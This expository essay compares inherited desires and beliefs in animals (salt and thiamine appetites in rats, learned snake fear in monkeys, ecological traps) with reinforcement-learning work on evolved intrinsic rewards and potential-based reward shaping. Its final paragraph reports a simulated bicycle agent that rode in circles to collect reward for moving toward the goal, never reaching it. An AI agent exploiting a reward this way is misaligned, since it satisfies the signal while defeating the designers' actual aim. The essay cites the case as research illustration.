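Rats sometimes drink far more salt than they need. One group of rats on a low-sodium diet lost 1.5 milliequivalents of sodium after an injection and then drank 3.5. Rats that had to work progressively harder for each portion drank less than 2, about half of what they drank when they didn't have to work for it. Rats would behave this way if they enjoyed the taste and stopped when more wasn't worth the effort, but they might also do so if they were cautious and didn't know the size of their deficit. Rowland says the reason for the excess is unknown.

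A better experiment would give sodium-depleted rats two flavours. One is salty, but the experimenters drain the solution from the stomach before the body can absorb it. The other is neutral, and the experimenters always follow it with sodium through a tube. If the rats want to recover and can learn from the results, they should come to prefer the neutral flavour. If they want the taste of salt, they should keep choosing the salty flavour even after learning that the neutral one leads to recovery.

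"Want salt when short of sodium" is an observer's summary of the rats' behavior. A commenter on an earlier post by Byrnes objected to the idea that evolution had installed this goal in rats. The commenter argued that selection produced complicated machinery that happens to attach a positive value to certain imagined states, and that this seems like a simple goal only to humans, who share much of the machinery. The objection is a reasonable warning about how rats would behave in situations their ancestors never faced, but it doesn't affect the finding that they valued salt in a state that was new to them.

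### How rats find thiamine

Rats that lack thiamine also tend to end up eating food that contains it. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from a society for research on eating and drinking (SSIB), attributes this to the rats learning to avoid the food that made them deficient. The behavior had suggested a built-in appetite for the vitamin until Paul Rozin and his colleagues found this explanation.

In 1966, Rodgers and Rozin gave thiamine-deficient rats a choice between their familiar food and a new one. The rats always preferred the new food, even when only the familiar food contained thiamine, and in that case they took three or four days to go back to it. A sodium-depleted rat identifies the food it needs in seconds, but the thiamine-deficient rats apparently couldn't detect the vitamin at all and had to judge each food by how they felt after eating it.

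We would expect this from the difference in detectors. Sodium has its own taste receptor, but *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* (2026) reports that most vitamins and minerals have no known specific receptor, so animals have to learn which flavours accompany them. Protein seems to be an intermediate case. According to *Restriction of dietary protein leads to conditioned protein preference and elevated palatability* (2018), rats deficient in the amino acid lysine take about 30 minutes to start consuming more of it, which suggests they have to learn from its effects.

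Learning of this kind still depends on inherited information. Rozin and Kalat (1971), in *Specific Hungers and Poison Avoidance as Adaptive Specializations of Learning*, explain most specific hungers with two principles. "Belongingness" means that rats associate some kinds of events more readily than others, such as tastes with illness. "Long-delay learning" means that they can associate a taste with an illness that begins much later. Without these principles, a rat lacking a nutrient might associate its illness with the last sound it heard.

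*Tilting at the paper mills of Academe* (Garcia, 1981) describes an experiment that demonstrated belongingness. Thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered a sweet taste or set off a clicking light. Some then received foot shocks, and others became ill from X-rays. The shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, while the sick rats developed an aversion to the sweet taste.

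Belongingness resembles an inherited prior. Suppose a rat begins by thinking that a taste is nine times as likely as a light to be the cause of an illness. If the two always occur together before it falls ill, the evidence fits both causes equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds at nine to one. Any preference the rat shows for one cause must therefore predate the experiment. Part of it could come from earlier experience with food, but the general fact that food can make an animal ill seems to be built into how the rat learns rather than into what it wants.

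This learning may create a new desire. Zahorik and Maier gave thiamine-deficient rats a distinctive taste while they recovered. The rats came to prefer that taste both to new tastes and to tastes they associated with the deficiency, and they still preferred it after they had recovered. If they had wanted the taste only as a medicine, they would have had no reason to prefer it once they were well. The salt lever, by contrast, lost most of its attraction as soon as the need for salt had passed. Thiamine-deficient rats therefore seem to turn information about what is good for them into a taste within a few days, as selection does over generations.

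### Fears that are easy to learn

Monkeys' fear of snakes falls between an inborn desire and ordinary learning. Monkeys reared in laboratories usually show little fear of snakes, but they can acquire it by watching other monkeys. Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear other things as easily. They edited videotapes of frightened rhesus monkeys so that the animals seemed to react with the same kind of fear to a toy snake, a toy crocodile, artificial flowers or a toy rabbit. After 12 sessions, monkeys that had watched the snake or crocodile tapes were afraid of those objects, but monkeys that had watched the flower or rabbit tapes had not become afraid of flowers or rabbits.

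In 1990, Cook and Mineka used the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task with food rewards. The monkeys learned at similar rates with both, so the advantage of snakes seems to be specific to fear, and not a result of monkeys noticing snakes more than flowers.

The monkeys evidently inherit some information about snakes, which could take at least two forms. It could be a prior. A monkey might start with a probability of 0.2 that snakes are dangerous and 0.001 that flowers are, neither of which is high enough to frighten it. If another monkey is 20 times as likely to panic near something dangerous, seeing that panic raises the probabilities to about 0.83 for snakes and 0.02 for flowers. The inherited information could instead be a taste. A monkey might be born with a mild dislike of snakes, set at 0.5, and no dislike of flowers, and show fear only when its total dislike of an object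 exceeds 1. Watching another monkey panic near either object adds 0.6, which brings its dislike to 1.1 for snakes but only 0.6 for flowers. Both monkeys would behave like those in the experiment.

An experimenter could try to distinguish a dislike of snakes from an inherited belief that they signal danger by having monkeys make predictions. Suppose a loud noise follows half of all snake pictures and half of all flower pictures, and a monkey gets juice for correctly predicting whether the noise will come. A monkey that merely dislikes snakes has no reason to predict the noise more often after snake pictures, but one with the inherited belief should do so at first, with the difference fading as it learns the real odds.

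This also matters for the fears that Samuelson and Swinkels discuss. If monkeys have to see another monkey panic before they fear snakes, the inherited part of the fear can't protect the first monkey to meet a snake. Instead, it lets a group pass on a fear of snakes after very little experience, and keeps the group from spreading an equally strong fear of flowers just because one monkey once panicked near some.

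### When the cue no longer marks the benefit

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. In 1950, Sheffield and Roby reported that hungry rats learned to run through a maze for saccharin solution and kept working for it. The usual interpretation is that rats want sweetness for its own sake, because in nature sweet things contained sugar.

A rat that believed sweet things would feed it would also work for saccharin at first, but it should lose interest as it learned that saccharin didn't relieve its hunger. If a rat keeps working for saccharin, it therefore seems more likely to desire sweetness itself than to believe that sweet things are food. But it could also have an inherited belief that no experience can change, which in Bayesian terms means giving the connection between sweetness and energy a probability of 1. A rat with that belief should also act on it in other situations, for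 instance by eating less of its ordinary food after saccharin, while a rat that merely likes sweetness should eat as much as before.

An animal can also have difficulty learning that a food contains no energy. SSIB describes an experiment in which Zukerman and colleagues paired flavours with infusions into the stomachs of hungry mice. The mice learned to prefer a flavour paired with a glucose-like substance that provides no energy, but not one paired with fructose, which does. This is probably because a sensor in the gut responds to glucose and its imitation but not to fructose. The mice were right to learn from consequences, but the signal they used to judge those consequences could itself be wrong. An animal that persists with a useless food may therefore have had no evidence that it is useless.

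The salt appetite has a similar weakness with lithium. Spector reports that rats respond to the taste of lithium almost exactly as they do to sodium. Lithium salts can't relieve a sodium shortage and are poisonous in large enough amounts. Rats in the wild rarely encounter concentrated lithium, so there would have been little selection for telling the two apart.

Biologists call an environment an "ecological trap" when a once reliable cue now leads animals to prefer something harmful. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects light in the same way, and Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies swarmed over roads and laid their eggs on them, where the eggs die. Gwynne and Rentz described in 1983 how male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. Like a female's wing covers, the bottles were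 brown and shiny and had small bumps.

Both cases are often described as mistakes, which suggests that the mayfly believes the road is water and the beetle believes the bottle is a female. Another possibility is that neither insect has a false belief. The mayfly might want to lay eggs wherever the light is polarised, and the beetle might want to mate with anything brown, shiny and bumpy. Each would then be getting what it wants, and its behaviour would be a failure only in terms of reproductive success.

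Mayflies lay their eggs once and die soon afterwards, so an experimenter can't test whether they learn from failure. A better test would give them other evidence of whether water is present. If a mayfly treats polarised light as a sign of water, a dry surface should deter it when it lands, and it should accept real water that reflects less polarised light but provides other cues. If the light itself attracts it, neither the dryness nor the other cues should make much difference. With beetles, an experimenter could check whether a male that has spent time on a bottle behaves as though it had mated, for example by searching less for females. Even then, "belief" might be too strong a word for an insect whose visual system has only a crude detector for females. Distinguishing a false belief from a misdirected desire only makes sense if the animal can represent the female separately from the cue,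 and it isn't clear that a beetle can.

### Fewer children at higher incomes

Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition as evidence that people want things other than offspring. In most rich countries, women now have fewer than two children on average. This is in some ways easier to interpret than the behaviour of rats, because people can represent the cue and the benefit separately and can say what they believe.

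Contraception is the clearest evidence that a desire can exist without a false belief. A couple who use it know that sex will probably not lead to a child. If they wanted sex only to have children, this knowledge would remove their reason for it, just as the bad news about the food removed forager C's reason to eat. Sex is evidently a final goal for many people. For most of human history, sex usually led to children, so selection could favor reproduction without making people want children as strongly as they wanted sex.

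The decline in family size is harder to interpret. Economists point out that schooling makes children more expensive, that parents with higher wages give up more income to raise them, and that parents need fewer births when fewer children die. Lower child mortality can explain why births fell, but not why many couples choose to raise only one child when they could afford three. The other two explanations depend on parents weighing children against other things they want. That is compatible with Rayo and Robson's claim, but it doesn't show that evolution gave people those other desires to make up for missing information.

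A false belief could also contribute. Parents might want as many descendants as possible and think that one or two well-educated children will eventually give them more than four would. Researchers could test this by giving some couples reliable evidence about how many grandchildren families of different sizes have, then comparing their plans with those of couples who hadn't seen it. If the belief were responsible, couples who learned that larger families leave more descendants should plan to have more children. It seems unlikely that many would. Few people who could have more biological children with almost no effort or expense, by donating sperm for example, take any interest in doing so, even though they usually know that donating could give them more children.

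## Experiments in which only the reward function is inherited

A rat inherits a brain, a tongue and a way of learning along with its desires, so it is hard to tell which of them carries the information that salt relieves a salt shortage. In a simulation, a programmer can start every agent's life with no knowledge of its surroundings and pass only a reward function from one lifetime to the next. Any advantage over agents rewarded for fitness alone must then come from that function.

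Earlier experiments let agents inherit more than a reward function. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether agents could learn if natural selection was their only feedback. Each agent inherited an evaluation network, which judged how good its situation was, and the starting weights of an action network, which chose what to do. During its life, it adjusted the action network to get better evaluations. Populations survived to the end of the simulation more often with both learning and evolution than with either alone. But these agents inherited some behaviour as well as a goal, so their success doesn't show how much the goal contributed.

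Batali and Grundy (1996) argued in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that some inherited goal is unavoidable. Learning can make an animal fitter only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness, such as feeling pain when something damages it.

### The optimal reward function

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, stated the designer's problem formally. There is a learning agent *A*, a set *R* of reward functions it could have, a distribution *P* of environments, and a fitness function *F* that gives a score to an agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is

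*r*\* = arg max E[*F*(*h*)] over all *r* in *R*, where *M* ~ *P* and *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩

To evaluate a reward function *r*, the designer draws an environment *M* from the distribution, puts a newborn agent in it, and lets the agent learn from *r* for a lifetime. The designer then scores the resulting history *h* with the fitness function *F*, but the agent never sees this score. The designer repeats this in many environments, averages the scores, and keeps the reward function with the highest average.

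The obvious reward function for an agent to inherit is a fitness-based one, which rewards the agent only when its fitness rises. If *R*, the set of reward functions being compared, includes this one, the optimal reward function in *R* can't produce lower fitness, by definition. It produces higher fitness only if the agent is bounded in some way, for example by a short life.

The definition also refers to a particular agent. A reward function that is optimal for one kind of learner may be poor for another, so it can reflect facts about the learner as well as the world.

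### Hunger and thirst

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. At the start of each life, the simulation puts food in one corner and water in another, and they stay there. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink. Eating satisfies its hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness, but it works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty. Drinking adds nothing to fitness but ends the agent's thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

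The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. A state is the agent's position together with its hunger and thirst, so there are 144 states and, with six actions, 864 estimates, all of which start close to zero. After a step from *s* to *s*′ that brings a reward of *r*, the agent makes the update

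*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + 0.99 × max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over all actions *b*. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function gave a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst, and none could refer to the agent's position. This was the best one:

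| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function loses an extra 0.04 for every step it is thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. With much larger penalties, agents were thirsty less often but ate less. This makes sense because thirst returns quickly. If the food is ten steps from the water, the agent arrives without being thirsty only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a large thirst penalty gives the agent a good reason not to make the trip.

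The way Q-learning works suggests why the penalty helps. An agent rewarded only for eating first learns the value of eating, then the value of the square next to the food, and so on backwards, one step at a time. It can't learn that drinking is worthwhile until this process reaches the water. With the penalty, drinking immediately raises the reward from −0.05 to −0.01, so each agent can learn to drink without having to discover the connection between water and food.

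Part of the best function's advantage comes from giving hunger a small negative value, which is unrelated to water. Rewards that gave 1 for a meal and 0 for everything else did very badly, while fitness-based rewards with a small negative value for hunger did better. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agent's estimates of each action's value start near zero. If each hungry step gives a reward of -0.01, an action that doesn't lead to food soon comes to look worse than untried ones, so the agent tries those. Subtracting a constant from every reward wouldn't change the best plan for an agent that already knew its environment, so the negative value contains information about how this learner explores rather than about the grid.

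An observer could easily misread such a function, because the value of 1.0 in the table appears to make thirst desirable after a meal. But an agent can't choose whether its thirst returns while it is eating, which happens at about one meal in ten. The two values for a satisfied agent therefore matter only through their weighted average, about 0.55, and the search would have scored 0.55 and 0.55 about as well as 1.0 and 0.5.

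The reward function doesn't specify where the water is, so each agent has to learn its location. One agent's learned policy (the action it preferred in each state) took it back and forth between its food and water. Its preferences elsewhere on the grid were mostly random, because it seldom went there. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward function captures what is true in every environment, while the learned values capture what is true in only one. The experiment partly guaranteed this result, since no reward function could refer to position. But a reward for being in the north-east corner would have been useless anyway, because the water was equally likely to be in any corner.

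### Boxes that stay empty

The second experiment uses the same grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. When the agent opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step. The agent can eat the food inside during that step, and then the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. In one version, closed boxes always contain food and the agent lives for 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes are empty for the first 10,000.

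The set of reward functions was larger, about 54,000, and they could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, lists the best ones. Where the boxes were empty at first, a hungry agent received −0.01 when one of them was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was worth an extra 0.04 even if it was empty. The agents spent the first half of their lives learning to reach and open both boxes. When the food appeared, they began eating at close to their full rate, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

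The agent with the fitness-based reward ended up mostly staying near one box and waiting for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. The agent with the best reward ended up running back and forth between the boxes, which takes fewer steps in most environments. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

During the first 10,000 steps, nothing in the agent's experience suggests that boxes matter, so it could not have learned that they do. An inherited belief would not necessarily have helped. An agent born believing that boxes contain food would have found them empty thousands of times and, if it learned from this, would have stopped opening them. Empty boxes would not have contradicted a belief that food would appear at step 10,000, but this agent's states don't include the time. The reward is useful here because it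 persists despite the evidence, which is also why Forager B's taste did harm.

Psychologists use "intrinsic motivation" for doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Singh and colleagues mention hungry rats that would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and monkeys that press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. There is evidence that exploring is a final goal for these animals, rather than something they learned to like because it led to food. A stimulus that an animal likes only because it predicts food loses its appeal when food stops following it, but the opportunity to explore stays appealing without food. Singh and colleagues think such a goal differs only in degree from the desire for food or sex, since all of them merely predict evolutionary success.

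### A reward that corrects a faulty model

Their longer paper adds an experiment in which the agent has a false model of its world. The agent is a bird on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors joined at the left. A worm is at the right-hand end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only from that square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors.

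The bird learns a model of its environment and plans with it at every step. The model bases its predictions only on what the bird currently observes, so it can't represent the fact that a corridor the bird has just checked is empty. After the bird finds a worm somewhere, the model keeps predicting that the bird may find another there. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5.

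The other reward functions combined two features:

*r* = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second feature is 0 when *c* is 1, 0.9 when *c* is 10, and close to 1 when *c* is large. With the best values, β₁ = 0.147 and β₂ = 0.989, the birds ate 408.7 worms.

The birds' model still predicted worms in the wrong places, but the reward led them to go elsewhere. Samuelson and Swinkels describe this kind of correction, and Singh and colleagues cite their paper as a related view. The result also shows again that the strength of a desire can be a poor measure of its object's value. A bird gets about six times as much reward for an action it hasn't taken for ten steps as for a worm, though only worms raise its fitness.

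A better memory would have helped the bird more than this reward does. A bird that remembered which ends it had checked since its last meal would need about nine steps per worm and could eat over 1,100 worms. The reward function also needs a memory to keep track of *c*. Information about where the bird has recently been is available to the reward function but not to the model the bird plans with.

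### Evolving the reward as a program

Singh and colleagues found their reward functions by testing every candidate on a list. Testing each of the 3,240 functions in the hungry-thirsty experiment for even one lifetime takes 243 million steps. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with genetic programming. Each reward function was a small program that calculated a reward from the state of the environment. The programs that led to the fittest agents produced modified copies, and this process repeated for many generations.

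In the hungry-thirsty world, programs that received only the agent's hunger and thirst did better than the best function from the original list, since they could use values between the listed ones. Programs that also received the agent's position lagged behind these until about the tenth generation, but ended up slightly better. The food's location changed from life to life, so the programs could not have used position to encode it. But food and water were always in corners, so a program might, for example, have used position to discourage agents from lingering in the middle of a room.

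Niekum also gave some programs two or four extra inputs that were random numbers. Evolution slowed only a little, which suggests that the programs soon evolved to ignore the random inputs. This partly answers the objection that the experimenter decides in advance what a reward function will be about. But the programs still needed a detector for thirst, just as a rat needs a receptor for sodium.

*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identifies three kinds of problem in which searching for reward functions should be especially useful: those where the agent faces a range of environments, where the environment changes, and where the agent's life is short. Langdon, who compiled a bibliography of the field, describes the improvement as slight in unchanging worlds but larger in changing ones and for short-lived agents. An agent with plenty of time in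 a stable world can learn most of the information that the reward function would have supplied.

### Rewards learned across lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward function and trained it by gradient descent. Their method has two kinds of reward. The extrinsic reward comes from the task and measures the agent's success, as fitness did in the earlier experiments. The intrinsic reward comes from the network, and the agent learns only from this reward.

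Each lifetime begins with a new task and an agent whose policy is random. The agent acts, receives intrinsic rewards, and adjusts the parameters θ of its policy to get more of them. The designer's algorithm then works out how a small change in the parameters η of the reward network would have altered the policy, and how that would have affected *G*, the total extrinsic reward over the lifetime:

d*G*/dη = (d*G*/dθ) × (dθ/dη)

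The algorithm changes η in the direction that raises *G*. Tracing the effect of η on *G* through a whole lifetime would take too much computation, so the algorithm traces it through five policy updates and uses a second network to estimate the remaining extrinsic reward. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times.

They tested the method in four small grid worlds, where a lifetime consists of many short episodes.

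| World | True in every lifetime | What each agent has to find out | Episodes per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One invisible goal is somewhere in four rooms | Where the goal is | 200 |
| Random ABC | Object A is worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5 | What A and C are worth | 50 |
| Key-Box | The agent must pick up a key before it can open box A, B or C | Which box is best | 5,000 |
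| Non-stationary ABC | A and C are worth 1 and −1, and swap every 250 episodes | Which of them is good now | 1,000 |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then to go straight back to it in later episodes. Two standard exploration rewards, one for rarely visited states and one for curiosity, also encouraged agents to search, but kept distracting them after they had found the goal. Unlike those rewards, the learned reward reflected the fact that there is only one goal.

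An agent in Random ABC can reach one object per episode. The best simple strategy is to try A, then C, then keep choosing the better of the two. This averages about 0.39 per episode, compared with 0.25 for always choosing C. Agents trained with the learned reward came close to this strategy and learned to avoid B, whose value is never above zero.

Like water in the hungry-thirsty world, the key in Key-Box is worth nothing in itself, but the agent can't succeed without it. The positions of the key, the boxes and the agent change in every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as possible.

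In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still better a few episodes before A and C swapped values. The agent's choices became more random, and it adapted quickly when the swap came. It behaved as if it expected a change, although its policy could not represent one.

Agents with the other rewards inherited nothing from earlier lifetimes, so their worse performance isn't surprising. The comparison shows that a reward function can transmit this kind of information, but it doesn't show that a reward function does so especially well.

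These reward functions also resemble a simple desire much less than a taste for water does. The reward network receives the agent's entire history, including the extrinsic rewards, and has a memory that lasts from one episode to the next, which the agent's policy lacks. When an agent goes to C in the second episode because it tried A in the first, the reward network has kept track of what A was worth. Zheng and colleagues found that access to the history was crucial, since networks that saw only the current step did much worse. Each new agent therefore inherits a system that learns about its environment and guides it by changing its rewards. Someone who counts everything in the reward function as part of the goal would have to say that the goal contains current information about A as well as inherited facts.

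### Knowing what to pursue and knowing how

Zheng and colleagues distinguish knowledge of "what" an agent should strive to do, which a reward can encode, from knowledge of "how" to behave, which a policy can encode. A reward influences behaviour only through learning, so it takes longer than a policy to have an effect, but it may remain useful when the agent's body or way of learning changes.

One grid-world experiment compared agents that inherit only a learned reward function with agents that inherit a policy through RL² or MAML. RL² passes on a network with a memory that can adapt to a new task without further training, while MAML passes on starting weights that need only a few updates to suit a new task. The RL² and MAML agents did well from their first episodes because they already knew how to move around the grid, whereas the reward-only agents had to start from random behaviour. The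 reward-only agents still overtook the MAML agents and eventually performed about as well as the RL² agents, although the RL² agents did better over the whole lifetime.

The researchers then reversed the controls in Random ABC, so that the action for left moved the agent right and the action for up moved it down. RL² and MAML did poorly, since the inherited policies relied on the old controls. New agents with the learned reward could still learn, because the reward depended on where they went, not on which action took them there. The learned reward also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves and for agents that used Q-learning, although it had been trained with agents that used a different algorithm. An inherited policy does not include diagonal moves, and it is unclear how RL² or MAML could be adapted to the extra moves or to Q-learning.

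Zheng and colleagues think the best place to store knowledge in an agent depends on which knowledge the task requires, and they say they are not trying to show that rewards are better than other parts of the agent. Their tests support this caution because they changed the agents' controls but kept the facts that the reward depended on. If B had become the most valuable object, the learned reward might still have steered new agents away from it, however well they could move.

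None of these tests compares an inherited reward function with an inherited belief. An agent that maximized only extrinsic reward, but inherited the correct probabilities for the values of A, B and C, would also have known what to pursue after the controls changed, and would have had to relearn only what each action did. The advantage over RL² and MAML therefore comes from keeping facts about objects separate from habits of movement, which either a reward function or a model of the world can do.

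### Knowledge built into the network

Other researchers have let evolution shape the whole network and given the agent no reward. In *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Chen and colleagues (2020) evolved small networks that inherited their connections, structure and rules for changing during life. The fitness score determined which networks reproduced, but the networks never received it.

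In the main test, the agent follows a path that forks twice and leads to one of four endings. It sees only small grey images, in which the forks all look the same. A bright square in the image marks one ending as the goal. The agent has 100 episodes, and at a random point between the 35th and the 65th, the goal moves to another ending.

After 200 generations, the best networks found the goal and adapted quickly when it moved. They outperformed RL² and MAML when those methods also received only the images. RL² also solved the task when it received its usual additional inputs, including the reward and its own previous action. A version of the evolved system also learned to navigate a maze in the video game Minecraft.

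In one network, some neurons had positive activity when the bright square was visible and negative activity when it wasn't. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues describe this as being born with the knowledge of what counts as a sign of reward, though they didn't find such neurons in every successful network. It could just as well be a desire for bright squares, because the network has no separate parts for expectations and desires, and the task doesn't distinguish them, since the square always marks success. In the experiments with inherited rewards, the programmer separated the agent's goal from its knowledge by deciding which component would supply the reward, but here evolution didn't need to separate them.

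Researchers have continued to work on both approaches, mostly in simulation. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* places learning agents in a simulated world with a simplified form of evolution, instead of giving them a fixed, human-specified reward. Engineers now also have language models write reward functions as code, which can draw on knowledge from outside the simulation.

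*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports that networks learned considerably faster when they inherited starting weights evolved over many generations. Selection acted on how well each network performed after a period of learning. One reviewer of the paper observed that the evolved networks had become better at learning the task but had not learned the task itself. They resemble Rozin's rats, which inherited a way of learning about food but not the knowledge of which food to eat. Another reviewer suggested that it would be more realistic to evolve the networks on a range of tasks and then test them on a particular one, as the experiments with inherited rewards do.

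## When a reward works as temporary advice and when it changes the goal

The agents in the last section that kept opening empty boxes did so because their reward function rewarded opening a box, whatever was inside. A designer can also add a reward whose influence disappears as the agent learns. Whether the influence lasts depends on the form of the added reward, and a theorem from 1999 identifies a form that does not change the agent's goal.

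### Rewards that cancel out

Engineers often add rewards to guide a learner towards behaviour that it would take too long to discover, a practice called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. In their method, the designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

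F(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor, by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over a path through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, multiplied by the same power of γ each time, so these potentials cancel. If the designer gives a potential of zero to any state where the task ends, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whichever route the agent took.

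Suppose a forager can walk from its camp to a ridge. From the ridge, it can walk back to camp or on to a spring, where it gets a reward of 10 and the task ends. The discount factor is 0.9, and the designer sets the potentials at 4 for the camp, 8 for the ridge and 0 for the spring.

| Move | Ordinary reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Camp to ridge | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 |
| Ridge to camp | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 8 = −4.4 |
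| Ridge to spring | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 |

A forager that goes straight to the spring gets extra rewards of 3.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −4. One that turns back once on the way gets 3.2 − 0.9 × 4.4 + 0.81 × 3.2 − 0.729 × 8, which is also −4. The extra rewards therefore lower the value of the direct route from 9 to 5 and that of the longer route from 7.29 to 3.29, so the direct route is still better by 1.71.

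Because the terms cancel on every path, they also cancel on average when chance affects where the agent ends up. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) adds that the value of every policy from a given state falls by the same amount. Policies that were nearly the best therefore remain nearly the best.

The ideal potential is each state's true value under the best policy, which is 9 for the camp and 10 for the ridge. Each correct move then brings a total reward of 0, while turning back on the ridge immediately brings −1.9. A forager that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly, because the designer has already worked out the later steps.

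Designers rarely know the true values, but a rough estimate can help. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent moved on a grid where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that estimate as the potential. In another experiment, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and they based one potential on the assumption that all five legs were equally long.

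### The same advice as a starting estimate

A designer can achieve the same effect without changing the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One starts with the estimates *Q*₀(*s*, *a*) and receives the extra rewards. The other receives only the ordinary rewards but starts with *Q*₀(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*). Wiewiora proves that each experience changes their estimates by the same amount.

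For example, suppose *Q*₀ is zero everywhere, the learning rate is 0.5, and both learners walk from the camp to the ridge. The first gets an extra reward of 3.2. Its estimates start at 0, so its error is 3.2 and its estimate for this move rises by half of that, from 0 to 1.6. The second gets no reward, but its estimates start at 4 at the camp and 8 at the ridge. Its error is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, so its estimate for the move also rises by 1.6, from 4 to 5.6.

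The two learners' estimates still differ by 4, the potential of the camp, for every action available there. The learners therefore rank those actions identically. They also choose them with the same probabilities if each learner's choices depend only on the differences between its own estimates, as they do in most standard methods.

Such a reward carries knowledge much as a prior does, and experience can override it. If the spring has dried up, the second learner's estimates eventually fall to zero. The first learner's fall to −4 at the camp and −8 at the ridge, which exactly offsets the extra rewards, so neither learner has a lasting reason to climb the ridge. If the reward for half-open boxes had taken this form, the agents would have lost it when the boxes opened fully, so they would have had no lasting reason to open empty ones.

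A potential is only partly like a prior. A potential of 8 for the ridge combines a fact about where the ridge leads with how much the forager values water. If the forager stopped wanting water, a prior about the spring's location would still be correct, but the potential would be misleading. A potential also doesn't show how confident the designer was. A Bayesian agent gives up a well-supported prior more slowly than a guess, but how quickly a Q-learner abandons a potential depends on its learning rate.

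A bad potential can also waste much of an agent's time, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal even once. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows on a 25-by-25 grid that even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. When the potentials are the true values, each correct move gives a total reward of zero. If the agent's estimates also start at zero, trying a correct move doesn't make it look better than the untried moves. Starting the estimates slightly below zero solves the problem, because a correct move then looks better than the untried ones once the agent has tried it.

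Wiewiora proves the equivalence for Q-learning and extends it to other methods that update their estimates in a similar way. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict, and cites a proof that certain kinds of shaping speed up learning in agents that learn a model of their environment. Ng and colleagues' theorem is more general in this respect because it concerns which policy is best, not how an agent finds it.

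### A reward for progress

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

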